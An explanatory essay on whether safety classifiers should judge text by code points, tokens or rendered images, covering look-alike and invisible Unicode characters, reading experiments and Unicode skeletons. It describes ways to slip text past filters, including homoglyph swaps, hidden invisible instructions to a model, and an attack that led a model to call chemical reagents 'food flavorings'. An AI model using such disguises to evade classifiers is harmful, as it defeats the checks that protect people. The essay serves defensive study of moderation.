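# Should Safety Classifiers Judge Text by What a Human Reader Would Perceive?

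## Three views of the same text, and whose reading counts

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a text is harmful and whether to block it, flag it or let it pass. Social networks use classifiers to screen posts, and AI companies use them to screen what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer. A classifier can judge a text in one of three forms. A computer stores a message as a list of numbers, one for each character. A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, receives the message as a series of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A screen shows the message as a picture, the only form most people ever see. The choice makes little difference for ordinary text, but it matters when somebody writes a word with unusual characters, whether by accident, for decoration or to slip past a filter.

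### One word in three forms

Replacing the Latin e in "refund" with the Cyrillic е, a letter used in Russian and several other languages, produces "rеfund", which looks the same on nearly any screen.

Unicode, the standard that almost all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin e is U+0065 and its Cyrillic lookalike is U+0435, so both spellings have six code points and differ only in the second. Software stores code points as bytes. MDN's *Code point*, a reference entry for web developers, explains that one code point can become different bytes under different encodings. In UTF-8, the most common encoding on the web, the Latin e takes one byte and the Cyrillic е takes two, so the original word is six bytes long and the altered one is seven. A program that compares the two strings by code points or by bytes finds them unequal, and an exact search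 for one will not find the other.

The swap also changes the token view, usually by more. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a vocabulary of pieces that occurred often in the text used to build it. A common English word tends to have its own token, but the same word with one Cyrillic letter hardly ever occurred in that text, so the tokenizer has to assemble it from smaller pieces. The blogger paultendo, in *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, gives the example of "assumes", which is a single token in Latin letters but splits into several when its first letter is Cyrillic.

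To display text, software looks up a glyph, a shape from a particular font, for each code point or group of code points. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* distinguishes this abstract shape from the glyph image, the concrete marks on a display. The rendered image of a string is the picture produced by drawing it in one font, at one size, with one layout. IANA, which keeps the internet's registries of names and numbers, lists the Latin e as identical to the Cyrillic е in a table of look-alikes between scripts. If a font draws them identically, swapping one for the other leaves every pixel of the rendered image unchanged. If the font lacks Cyrillic letters, the software will borrow the е from another font, and the borrowed letter may stand out a little.

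Characters like these two, with different code points but similar glyphs, are called look-alike characters, or homoglyphs. Invisible characters are code points that normally draw nothing, such as the zero-width space, which marks a place where a line may break. Inserting a zero-width space in the middle of "refund" leaves the picture unchanged but adds one code point and three bytes to the string.

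| View of "refund" | Latin letters only | With a Cyrillic е | With a zero-width space inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code points | 6 | 6, one of them different | 7 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Tokens | often a single one | usually several | usually several |
| Rendered image | "refund" | the same in most fonts | the same |

### What a safety classifier does

Each safety classifier usually covers one area of risk. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes running small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, then passing what they flag to a slower, more careful one. Developers traditionally train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples, from which it infers where the boundary lies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy along with the text and reason about whether the text falls under it. A gaming forum's owner could write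 a policy against posts about cheating, and a review site's owner could write one against fake reviews.

Such programs were first used to screen what people write for the public. The digital-rights group EFF traces automated moderation back to spam filters and lists of forbidden words, which work by comparing strings. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. A scam might well use the word "refund", and a word list with only the Latin spelling would not match the Cyrillic one.

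A classifier can also check the text going into or out of a language model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that receives a user's request before the model does, labels it safe or unsafe, and assigns a category of harm. Other classifiers check the model's answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) treats the two jobs as related, because whether an answer is unsafe depends on the prompt that led to it. The AI company Anthropic came to the same view after attacks on its own classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* recounts that in some attacks, a model was led to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The answer looked innocent by itself but much less so beside the question, and the company's newer classifier reads both together. This disguise uses ordinary letters, so it would go undetected whether the classifier read the text as code points, tokens or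 pictures. The choice among those views affects which words the classifier finds in a text, but it must still judge whether those words are harmful.

A classifier can get that judgement wrong by passing a harmful text, which is a miss, or by flagging a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Researchers report misses as a share of all harmful texts and false alarms as a share of all harmless ones. Neither number means much alone, since a program that flags everything never misses. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic, or 500 per million. Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content did far worse. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) cites internal Meta documents, leaked by Frances Haugen, showing that they wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time.

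### Two requirements on a view

Let R(s) stand for the words that a reader recovers from a string s, and V(s) for the form in which a classifier receives that string. A good view would meet two requirements:

1. If R(s) = R(t), then V(s) = V(t). Strings that people read alike should reach the classifier in the same form.
2. If R(s) ≠ R(t), then V(s) ≠ V(t). Strings that people read differently should stay distinct.

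Raw code points fail the first requirement. The two spellings of "refund" are different strings, and a classifier trained on only one may miss the other. Code points easily meet the second requirement, because software can always distinguish different sequences of characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) starts from the fact that people can confuse strings that software distinguishes. One of its examples is "paypal" spelled with some Cyrillic letters, which a customer could easily mistake for the real name.

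An obvious repair is normalization, which means rewriting strings into a standard form before comparing them. Deleting every invisible character, for instance, would remove the zero-width space in "refund", but it would violate the second requirement. The Unicode Consortium cites a Persian word that means "names of" but means "a letter" when one invisible character is added. That character stops two neighbouring letters from joining, and a Persian reader sees the gap. Deleting it makes the two expressions identical.

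The rendered image works best on these examples because it keeps the Persian expressions distinct and makes both spellings of "refund" look the same. It works less well when different words look identical. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, looks the same as the English "cop", and a person tells them apart by the rest of the sentence. A classifier that receives an image of only the word can't tell them apart, but one that receives the whole message may be able to.

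A classifier can compensate for a failure of the first requirement much more easily than for a failure of the second. When a view merges two strings, the classifier has to give both the same verdict, so if only one is harmful, it either misses the harmful one or flags the harmless one. When a view splits strings that people read alike, a capable classifier can still learn to treat them alike. Large language models already do much of this. Paultendo gave four models documents containing look-alike characters and found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 understood every one, even with 57% of the characters replaced. But the test used just over 130 calls, on documents whose context provides strong clues, and it measured comprehension rather than moderation.

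Models did less well in a test of moderation itself. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had twelve general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge Chinese messages in which similar-looking forms replaced some characters. The miss rate was 6.1 percentage points higher than for the same messages unaltered, and the false alarm rate was 4.7 points higher. So even large models don't fully repair the altered text, and their errors affect harmless writers too. Wang and colleagues caution against treating an odd appearance as evidence of harm, since dialect forms, mixed scripts and playful typography all look odd to a machine.

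Both requirements also simplify by treating reading as all or nothing. Resemblance comes in degrees, and a series of changes, each barely visible, can turn one letter into a plainly different one. The Unicode Consortium's method for comparing look-alikes, which reduces each string to a "skeleton", ignores degrees of resemblance because measuring them would take much more computation. The Consortium accepts that the method therefore sometimes matches strings it shouldn't.

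### Two mismatches between people and machines

People can read the Cyrillic spelling of "refund", but a simple classifier doesn't recognize the word. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, measured this gap when language software was much weaker than it is now. They replaced random characters with similar-looking ones and asked six people to write out the original sentences. Even when each character had an 80% chance of replacement, the readers got at least 93% of the characters right on average. The software of the day lost up to 82% of its performance on individual tasks. Eger and colleagues pointed to the way it represented characters, as separate units with no built-in information about which ones look alike. Today's large models handle such text far better, but a word list that relies on exact matches still misses these spellings.

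Invisible characters produce the opposite mismatch, in which a machine reads something that people do not see. The Unicode Consortium classes some code points as "default ignorable", which means that software should not display them unless it explicitly supports them. The characters still remain in the string, and a tokenizer will normally turn them into tokens, so a message that displays only "refund" can contain a hidden instruction to a model. However, their presence alone does not prove that the writer meant to hide anything. Sri Lanka's name in Sinhala, one of the country's languages, contains an invisible joiner, and without it the first part of the name appears in a form that the Unicode Consortium calls unacceptable.

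Changing the classifier's view of the text can close one of these gaps and open the other. A classifier that works from the rendered image will recognise "refund" in either alphabet, but it will miss the instruction that people cannot see.

### Whose reading is the standard

R need not stand for a human reader, but the human reading seems right for abuse, threats and fraud aimed at people. An insult does its damage when somebody reads it, and a fake refund notice works only if the victim can read it. A string does little harm of this type if no recipient can decipher it, whatever a machine might extract from it. Strange code points don't reduce the harm if every recipient can still read the string.

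A prompt, by contrast, goes to a model, which acts on the tokens it receives regardless of how the text would look to a person on a screen. Anthropic's newer system comes close to adopting the model's own reading. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an exchange) and sends anything suspicious on for closer examination. Because the probe works from the model's own processing of the text, it doesn't need to account for how the text looks. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, and a web forum has no equivalent for its human readers.

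The two standards mostly agree on look-alike characters. If a model understands an altered contract just as a lawyer would, then only the filter in front of the model has misread it. The standards conflict on invisible characters. People read "refund" the same way whether or not an invisible instruction follows it, so with a human R the first requirement calls for the same form in both cases. A model reads the two differently, so with the model's R the second requirement calls for different forms, and no single view can satisfy both requirements.

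A moderator also has to screen text without always knowing who or what will receive it. Many blind people listen to text through a screen reader, and paultendo warns that it may not pronounce an altered "not" as the normal word, which could turn medical advice into its opposite. How the text looks on the screen has little to do with what that listener perceives. A public post may reach thousands of people and also an AI assistant that a reader has asked to summarise it. A chatbot's answer usually goes to a person, but another program may take it as input.

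## What human readers recover from altered text

Whether a classifier should treat two strings alike depends on R(s), the words that a reader recovers from a string s. Finding R(s) takes experiments on people, since it can't be looked up in a table the way a code point can. Psychologists have timed how fast people recognise words and tracked their eyes as they read sentences, and computer scientists have asked people to write down what an altered text says. The psychologists mostly wanted to explain how reading works, but they studied two kinds of alteration that also matter to a moderator: replacing a letter with a similar-looking character, and changing the order of the letters.

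### Masked priming

Masked priming measures how much of a word a reader picks up from a string that appears for less than a tenth of a second. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, used a typical version, in which each trial had four steps:

1. A row of hash signs appears in the middle of the screen for half a second.
2. The prime, a string in capitals such as "484NDON", replaces the hash signs for 40 milliseconds (ms).
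3. The target, a string in small letters such as "abandon", replaces the prime and stays until the person answers or two seconds pass.
4. The person presses one key if the target is a word and another if it isn't, and the computer records the response time.

The hash signs and the target mask the prime, so people are generally unaware of what it was, and the experimenters don't mention it. The prime can still help people recognize the target faster. If they respond faster to "abandon" after one prime than after another, that prime conveyed more of the word.

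Some of the earliest results concern uppercase and lowercase letters. The word "kiss" looks much like "KISS", while "edge" looks quite unlike "EDGE". Kinoshita and colleagues recount that Bowers, Vigliocco and Haan found that seeing the lowercase word first sped up recognition of the uppercase word by about the same amount in both cases. Readers seem to convert shapes into abstract letters very quickly, and the exact shape hardly matters after that. This complicates the case for judging text as a picture. People read "edge" and "EDGE" as the same word, but their images share few pixels, so an image-based classifier has to learn which differences in shape to ignore.

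Shape matters more when the character is not a letter. In an experiment by Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras, the prime "M4T3R14L" sped up recognition of MATERIAL almost as much as the word itself did. The prime "M5T6R28L", whose digits don't resemble the letters they replace, helped little more than a prime with the wrong letters in those places.

### Digits and letters as look-alikes

Kinoshita and colleagues asked whether a similar-looking letter would work as well as a similar-looking digit. They chose 120 seven-letter words, each with at least three letters from the set A, I, S and B, and replaced all of those letters in the prime. An A, for instance, became a 4 or an H, which both resemble it, or a 6 or a D, which do not. A separate test, in which people had to identify single characters after a brief flash, confirmed that they confused H with A about as often as they confused 4 with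 A. The 37 students in the main experiment gave these average response times:

| Prime for "abandon" | Replacement characters | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| ABANDON | none | 504 ms |
| 484NDON | similar digits | 509 ms |
| HRHNDON | similar letters | 519 ms |
| DWDNDON | dissimilar letters | 527 ms |
| 676NDON | dissimilar digits | 530 ms |
| PRODUCT | an unrelated word | 557 ms |

Responses were 21 ms faster when the substituted digits resembled the original letters than when they didn't, and about as fast as with the intact word. For substituted letters, resemblance made a difference of only 8 ms, which could be due to chance. Kinoshita and colleagues explain that a person deciding whether a string is a word expects letters, so a 4 has no competing reading and is treated as a slightly odd A. An H is itself a letter, so evidence that it is an H counts against its being an A.

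Two years later, the same researchers tested this explanation in *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition* (Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues, 2015). They showed people a three-letter string such as "ABI" and asked whether the next one was the same. For one group, the non-matching strings used letters such as H, R and L, so people had to tell H from A. Similar-looking letters gave them no advantage as primes (−2 ms). For the other group, the non-matching strings used C, Z, E and Y, so people didn't have to tell H from A, and similar letters gave a 30 ms advantage. Similar digits helped both groups. How well one character can substitute for another therefore depends partly on what the reader is trying to distinguish, and a fixed table of look-alikes can't record that.

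Marcet and Perea later reached a different conclusion about letters. *Breaking the boundaries* (Fernández-López, Perea and Marcet, 2023) describes their finding that people recognised OBJECT faster after "obiect" than after "obaect", and about as fast as after "object". This suggests that a look-alike letter helps recognition nearly as much as the right one, whereas Kinoshita's results suggest it helps hardly more than any other wrong letter. Marcet and Perea changed one letter inside the word, while Kinoshita and colleagues changed at least three out of seven.

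In a newer experiment, *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable*, Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues (2026) again changed a single inner letter, but used capitals for the prime and small letters for the target, as Kinoshita and colleagues had. Thirty Spanish speakers took 593 ms to recognise "neutral" after NEUTRAL, 601 ms after NEVTRAL and 608 ms after NEZTRAL. In the statistical model, the look-alike V had an advantage of about 8 ms over the Z, with a 95% interval from 3 to 14. Kinoshita and colleagues found a gap of the same size but could not tell it from chance, with about a third as many responses per condition. The measurements therefore conflict less than the conclusions did. A look-alike letter probably helps a little, and a look-alike digit helps more. How close a look-alike letter comes to the original remains unsettled, because the prime "obiect" worked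 as well as "object", but responses after NEVTRAL were about 9 ms slower than after NEUTRAL in the model.

Readers can also take two adjacent letters for a single letter that looks similar. Marcet and Perea found that "docurnent", with "rn" in place of "m", primed DOCUMENT about as well as the correct spelling. Fernández-López and colleagues tried the reverse, drawing two letters such as "i" and "r" as one joined shape. The joined shape worked better than leaving out the "i" but no better than leaving out the "r", which suggests readers mostly saw an "i".

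In their 2026 study, Marcet and colleagues tested whether readers confuse the order of letters more easily when the letters look alike. Before each target, they showed readers a prime that either had two inner letters swapped, as in DERPESIÓN for "depresión", or had two wrong letters in the same places. Readers responded faster after the swapped prime, by about 12 ms when they judged whether the target was a word and by 18 ms when they compared two strings. This advantage was about the same whether the swapped letters looked alike, such as P and R, or different, such as L and S. Readers therefore seem to work out the order of letters after identifying them.

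Rendering text as an image solves the problem of lookalike characters for a classifier, but not the problem of misspellings. Replacing the "e" in "refund" with a Cyrillic "е" leaves the image unchanged. "Refnud" differs from "refund" both as a string and as an image, even though a person recovers the same word from it. A classifier therefore has to learn to recognise misspellings whether it reads characters or images.

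Masked priming is weak evidence of how many people would understand an altered message. The prime is on the screen for only 40 or 50 ms, so the experiments test just the first moments of recognition, and the differences in response time are a few hundredths of a second. Someone who has time to look at NEVTRAL can see that it contains a V. To study the effect of altered text that stays in view, researchers have used whole sentences.

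### Scrambled letters have a cost

A message that spread online in the early 2000s claimed that researchers at Cambridge University had found that people can easily read scrambled words, and that letter order hardly matters. The university had done no such research. A scientist at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, which does study reading, wrote a page explaining that the message contains some truth and several mistakes.

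Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested the claim by recording eye movements while people read sentences such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". According to a blog post, *jumbled letters*, participants read normal text at 255 words per minute. They slowed to 227 when the swapped letters were in the middle of words, 189 when they were at the end and 163 when they were at the beginning. Swaps in the middle therefore reduced reading speed by 11%, the figure that the Cambridge page also gives. Swaps at the beginning reduced it by 36%, so each word took 56% longer.

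White, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Eye movements when reading transposed text*, followed with a fuller comparison of inner and outer letters. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, then adapted their sentences for 20 young adults and 20 people aged 65 or over. They swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of five letters or more, about four words per sentence. The average time to read a sentence rose as follows:

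| Position of the swapped letters | Example | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 2,521 ms | 3,156 ms |
| Inside | porblem | 2,744 ms (+9%) | 3,585 ms (+14%) |
| End | problme | 3,200 ms (+27%) | 3,983 ms (+26%) |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 3,431 ms (+36%) | 4,647 ms (+47%) |

Readers answered 94% of questions about the sentences correctly, with no reliable difference between normal and scrambled text. Afterwards they went through the sentences on paper and circled any word they could not understand. Of the 40 readers, 31 circled none of the scrambled words, and nobody circled more than two. Warrington and colleagues had also mixed in random letter strings as a check, and readers circled nine in ten of those.

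Outer letters may matter more partly because they are easier to see. An inner letter is harder to pick out because it has neighbours on both sides, while the first and last letters have a space on one side. The first letter also seems to matter for reasons beyond visibility, perhaps because it narrows down what the word could be.

Alterations can also do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019), in *Reading without spaces*, gave French readers seven-word sentences in which three words had two inner consonants swapped. Silent reading took 12% longer, 2,107 ms instead of 1,875. When other volunteers read the sentences aloud, they pronounced 94% of the words correctly, down from 99%. Removing the spaces between words alone lowered accuracy to 85%, and doing both lowered it to 70%, a bigger loss than the two separate losses combined. The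 70% somewhat understates what people understood, because readers had only four seconds per sentence and Mirault and colleagues counted pronouncing a scrambled word as written as an error. Even so, a moderator can't estimate a message's legibility by adding up a fixed penalty for each alteration.

### Variation among readers

In the table above, swapping the first two letters of words slowed older readers much more than young ones. Warrington and colleagues repeated the experiment with software that corrected each word as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it, and the difference between the age groups disappeared. They conclude that, when first reading a word, older people process letter order much as young people do, and that the extra time comes from going back to check.

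Children with dyslexia read slowly, but an alteration may disturb them less than it disturbs faster readers. Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues (2024), in *Parafoveal Processing and Transposed-Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading*, studied 18 children with dyslexia, who took an average of 7.1 seconds to read a sentence, compared with 4.4 seconds for other children of the same age. Readers pick up some information about a word before looking straight at it, so the experimenters displayed a scrambled version, such as "enarly" for "nearly", until the child's eyes reached the word, then replaced it with the correct spelling. They measured the time from a child's first look at the word until the eyes moved past it, including any rereading. The scrambled preview added 48 ms for the other children of the same age and 66 ms for younger children with the same reading level as those with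 dyslexia, but it did not slow the children with dyslexia. Kirkby and colleagues suggest that these children store the spelling of words less precisely and so fail to notice the swap.

The differences may be small among skilled adults. Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024, *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*) used the same preview method with 100 students and staff at a British university and tested their vocabulary, spelling, comprehension and memory. A preview with two swapped letters ("mnokey" for "monkey") added about 8 ms to the time people first spent on the word, and a preview with two wrong letters ("mrekey") added another 33 ms. People with better language skills read faster overall, but the delay from swapped letters hardly varied with any of the test scores.

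Mirault and colleagues did find such a difference: people with larger vocabularies and better spelling lost more time to scrambled words. The two results are compatible, because Lee's readers only ever looked directly at correct words, while Mirault's had to read the scrambled ones. Lee and colleagues also tested mostly undergraduates, from whom we can infer little about the range of readers on a large social network. A string therefore has no single R(s), because different people recover its words at different speeds, and some will not recover them at all if the alteration is heavy enough.

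### People and models on the same altered text

A moderator mainly needs to know whether people can recover the message, which Eger and colleagues measured directly by having six people, all native or near-native speakers of English, write out altered sentences. The researchers chose the replacement characters in three ways:

- **Accents:** each letter received one fixed mark above or below it.
- **Names:** a letter gave way to a character whose official Unicode name mentions the same letter, such as "Latin small letter a with grave".
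- **Pixels:** a letter gave way to a character with a similar image on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels.

Accents made almost no difference to human readers. They reproduced 75% of the accented sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones, where they also made small copying mistakes. Text was hardest to read when letters were replaced with characters chosen for their similar pixels. This was partly because a similar-looking character can be a different letter, such as b for h, and partly because this method also altered digits and punctuation. Readers can rarely work out an altered digit from the rest of the sentence.

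Readers recovered at least 93% of the characters. At 93%, errors spread evenly across the text would still affect about three in ten five-letter words, though in practice they probably cluster in numbers and names.

The researchers then tested software on altered text in four tasks: working out how a word is pronounced, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, grouping words into phrases, and detecting toxic comments. The loss of up to 82% was in grouping words into phrases. Altering 40% of characters cut the accuracy of the word-labelling programs to below 60% of its normal level. The toxic-comment classifier's score fell least, dropping by 30% only when the researchers altered 90% of the characters. However, a program that learns nothing would score 0.5 on the measure used for this task, so the score had much less room to fall.

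Results for individual comments are more useful to a moderator. When 10% of characters were altered, 24% of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score, while only 3% of harmless comments received a higher one. The alterations therefore mainly caused toxic comments to be missed. In more than half of the cases where the score fell, the alterations had changed at least one word from the researchers' list of 20 offensive words.

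The figures of 93% and 82% don't measure exactly how far people outperformed the software, because people copied out sentences while the programs labelled them. No one tested whether people could still recognise an altered comment as toxic, since the sentences they read came from the word-labelling and phrase-grouping data. It is more useful to compare kinds of alteration. People found accents much easier than the replacements chosen by name, but the software did almost equally badly on both, so a text's difficulty for these programs had little to do with its difficulty for people.

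Eger and colleagues tried three defences. The first trained the program on altered text in which each character had a 20% chance of being replaced. The second represented each character by the pixels of its image, so that similar shapes would have similar representations. This was an early step towards language models that read pictures of text. Before the program read the text, the third defence replaced every unusual character with the standard one that looked most like it.

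Training on altered text helped with most tasks. When half the characters were altered, it raised the score for grouping words into phrases by 17 percentage points. Using pixels alone helped with pronunciation but slightly harmed the two tasks that label words. Combining the two defences worked better than using either alone. The combination raised the score for labelling nouns and verbs by about 20 points, compared with 12 for training alone. Replacing unusual characters almost completely reversed the addition of accents, but it slightly lowered performance on normal text, which sometimes legitimately contains foreign characters. On harder alterations, replacement did worse than the combination, except in detecting toxic comments. No defence restored normal performance in every case. With 90% of characters altered, even the combination left phrase grouping below 60% of its normal score.

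The size of the software's losses is now mostly of historical interest, but the human results are still useful as a standard for newer classifiers.

### Predicting whether people can read a word

A platform can't ask six people to type out every suspicious message, so Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, trained models to predict what people would find legible. To build their dataset, LEGIT, they took 7,600 common English words and replaced some of the letters with characters from more than 100 scripts. Each of 150 paid annotators saw two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original, and either picked the more legible one or answered that both were equally legible or that neither was legible. After each round, the researchers made the choices harder by narrowing the difference in how heavily the two versions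 were altered.

Three people judged every pair in the test set. All three agreed on 49% of pairs, two agreed on another 44%, and each gave a different answer on the remaining 7%. The researchers dropped the 7%, which removed some of the cases where readers differ most.

The best model, which started out as a program for reading text in images, had an F1 score of 0.91 when deciding whether an altered word was legible. F1 combines the share of words the model calls legible that are legible with the share of legible words it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Since about 68% of the test words were legible, a program that always answered "legible" would score about 0.81, so the model's advantage is smaller than 0.91 alone suggests. When choosing the more legible of two versions, the model agreed with people 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its F1 rose to 0.96 on words where all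 three annotators had agreed, so some of its errors reflect disagreement among people.

A second model, which processed the text as bytes rather than as images, scored 0.89. Seth and colleagues suggest that it had learned which characters look alike from web text, where people already use them interchangeably. A formula that used only the share of replaced letters and each replacement's rank in the list of look-alikes did much worse, agreeing with the researchers' own judgements just 57% of the time. Legibility evidently depends on which letters change and what replaces them, as the experiments on first letters would suggest.

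A moderator could not use these models in their current form, because the models take both the original word and the altered one as input. Seth and colleagues designed them from the viewpoint of an attacker, who knows what the message says and wants to keep it readable. A moderator has only the altered string and must work out which word it stands for before asking whether people would see that word. The models could still help build tests by filtering out altered examples that no person could read, since no classifier should have to catch those.

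The annotators' task also differed from reading. They never had to type the word, so someone who misread it could still call it legible. Seeing two versions at once gave them extra clues. They worked quickly, at about two seconds per pair, so they may have rejected words they could have deciphered with more patience.

### A measurable definition

These studies suggest a way to make "what a reader would perceive" precise. Choose a group of readers G and a set of conditions c, such as the font, the surrounding text and the time allowed. Show them the string s, ask what it says, and count the answers. Then

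P(w | s, G, c) = the share of readers in G who report the word w when they see s under conditions c.

This share is the legibility of s as a version of w, and R(s) is the most common answer, if enough people give it. Eger and colleagues came close to measuring this, with six people and whole sentences. LEGIT uses judgements of legibility instead of typed answers, and three judgements per pair are too few to distinguish a word that 60% of people can read from one that 90% can.

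The definition does not specify how many people must be able to read a meaning for it to count, and the answer depends on the harm. If 10,000 people see a threat and 30% can read it, it reaches 3,000 people, so a classifier should probably act on it even though most could not read it. Acting on a minority's reading would work poorly for accidental resemblances. If 2% of people misread a harmless surname as an insult, blocking the surname would punish its owner for a mistake few people make.

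Legibility also doesn't show whether the reader notices anything odd. According to the Cambridge page on scrambled text, people are often unaware of the misspellings they read. This matters little for an insult, which hurts whether or not the spelling looks strange. But a fake payment site depends on the victim not noticing that its name is slightly wrong. Asking people to write out the name would give the same result for a perfect imitation and an obvious one. To measure deception, an experimenter would have to ask whether, for example, the name looks genuine.

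In most of these experiments, people were also trying hard to read the text. Warrington's readers knew that some letters would be out of order, and Eger's knew that they had to recover the original. High legibility in a laboratory shows that people can read a message, but it doesn't show whether they will elsewhere. Someone scrolling through a feed may give up on a post that takes 36% longer to read, and none of these studies measured how often that happens.

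Context can change which word a reader recovers, as well as how easily they recover it. By itself, "clam" is a shellfish, but in "keep clam and carry on" most people will read "calm". LEGIT tested words in isolation, so it probably underestimates how much people can recover from a sentence. A classifier that judges words one at a time also lacks this context.

Finally, P depends on which scripts the readers know. Designers sometimes write Я for R to make an English title look Russian. An English speaker who knows no Russian will probably see a backwards R, since they know no other letter that looks like Я. A Russian reader knows it as a vowel pronounced "ya", and Kinoshita's account of competing letters predicts that they will find the English word harder to recognise. The studies here tested readers of English, French and Spanish, and their results may not carry over to Chinese, where an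 alteration can change one part of a character. A platform that serves many languages would need a separate estimate of legibility for each group of readers.

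## Judging the code points

Finding out what people read in a string takes volunteers and time, so programs that work on code points rely on tables instead. The Unicode Consortium publishes normalization tables, which group different encodings of the same letter, and a look-alike table, which groups characters with similar shapes. Both are fast and predictable, but they only approximate what a reader perceives. The Consortium built the look-alike table to protect identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses, so a moderator who applies it to whole messages is using it beyond its intended purpose.

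### Normalization

Unicode often allows the same text to be written in several ways. The é in "café" can be a single code point or an ordinary e followed by a combining accent, a code point that adds an accent to the letter before it. The two versions look the same, but a program that compares code points finds them unequal. Normalization Form C (NFC) joins a letter and its accent into one code point where possible, and NFD separates them. Converting both versions of "café" to the same form makes them identical.

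A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of more ordinary ones, such as wide letters used in East Asian typesetting, superscript digits and bold mathematical letters. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, Paultendo recommends NFKC for usernames, so that a name typed in wide letters matches the same name in ordinary ones. In running text, NFKC can change the meaning, since it turns "10²" into "102".

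Neither NFC nor NFKC changes the Cyrillic е in "rеfund". Normalization merges different encodings of one letter, but Unicode defines the Latin e and the Cyrillic е as two letters that look alike. Software relies on such distinctions to convert text to lower case, for example. The Cyrillic capital Н looks like a Latin H, but its small form is н, so a program that stored both capitals as one letter could not reliably convert it.

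### The skeleton of "refund"

The Consortium's security standard has a separate method for look-alikes. It computes a comparison form, called a skeleton, for each of two strings and counts the strings as confusable if their skeletons are equal. Suppose that someone writes "refund" with a Cyrillic е and a zero-width space in the middle. Version 18.0 of the standard, which the Unicode Consortium published in August 2026, gives four steps:

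1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents. This string has no accents, so nothing changes.
2. Remove every "default ignorable" character. This deletes the zero-width space.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, the character or sequence that the table uses to represent everything of that shape. The Cyrillic е becomes a Latin e, and the other five letters stay as they are.
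4. Convert to NFD again, in case step 3 introduced any accented letters.

The result is "refund" in Latin letters. The same steps leave the ordinary spelling unchanged, so the two skeletons match. If the text contains Hebrew, Arabic or another right-to-left script, the program first puts the characters in the order a screen would display them.

The table below compares the three forms on some altered words.

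| Pair | Do people read the same word? | NFC | NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" and "rеfund" with a Cyrillic е | yes | different | different | same |
| "refund" in ordinary and mathematical bold letters | yes | different | same | same |
| "refund" and "réfund" | nearly always | different | different | different |
| "refund" and "REFUND" | yes | different | different | different |
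| "test" and "teſt" with an old-fashioned long s | depends on the reader | different | same | different |
| "burn" and "bum" | usually not | different | different | same |

The first requirement is that strings people read alike should reach the classifier in the same form. Skeletons fail it on accents and capitals, which a moderator has to handle separately, and on some digits. The look-alike table pairs 1 with l and 0 with O, but not 4 with A, a swap that barely slowed Kinoshita's readers.

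Skeletons don't always meet the second requirement, that strings people read differently should stay distinct. For example, "burn" and "bum" have the same skeleton, because the table replaces every m with "rn". The two do look alike, as the "docurnent" experiment showed, but a filter that compared skeletons and listed "bum" as an insult would flag every message containing "burn". Paultendo reports in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* that the developers of Ergo, a chat server, dropped this replacement to reduce false alarms. Ergo also computes the skeleton before converting a name to lower case, because a capital I resembles a small l but a small i does not.

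The long s, which printers once used in words such as "Congreſs", shows how the two kinds of table can conflict. NFKC turns it into s, the letter it stands for, while the look-alike table turns it into f, the letter it resembles. Paultendo found 31 such disagreements in the data for Unicode 16.0: the long s, 16 variants of capital I, seven of the digit 0 and seven of the digit 1. Paultendo first called the look-alike table's answers wrong, then concluded that they were correct judgements about shape. The Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026) includes a report in which Paultendo asks for clearer documentation and no change to the table.

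The 31 characters are mostly rare, so they will seldom affect whether a message gets through, but they make the order of operations matter. A program that applies NFKC first converts "teſt" to "test", while one that computes only the skeleton converts it to "teft". Someone used to old books will read the word as "test", but someone who has never seen a long s may read it as "teft".

### Comparing strings and rewriting them

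Replacing each message with its skeleton could make it harder for a classifier to judge. The Unicode Consortium warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", because the output is a jumble, fit only for comparison with other skeletons. Even in plain English, the skeleton of "Item 10" is "lterrn lO", and a classifier trained on ordinary text would have seen few words like that.

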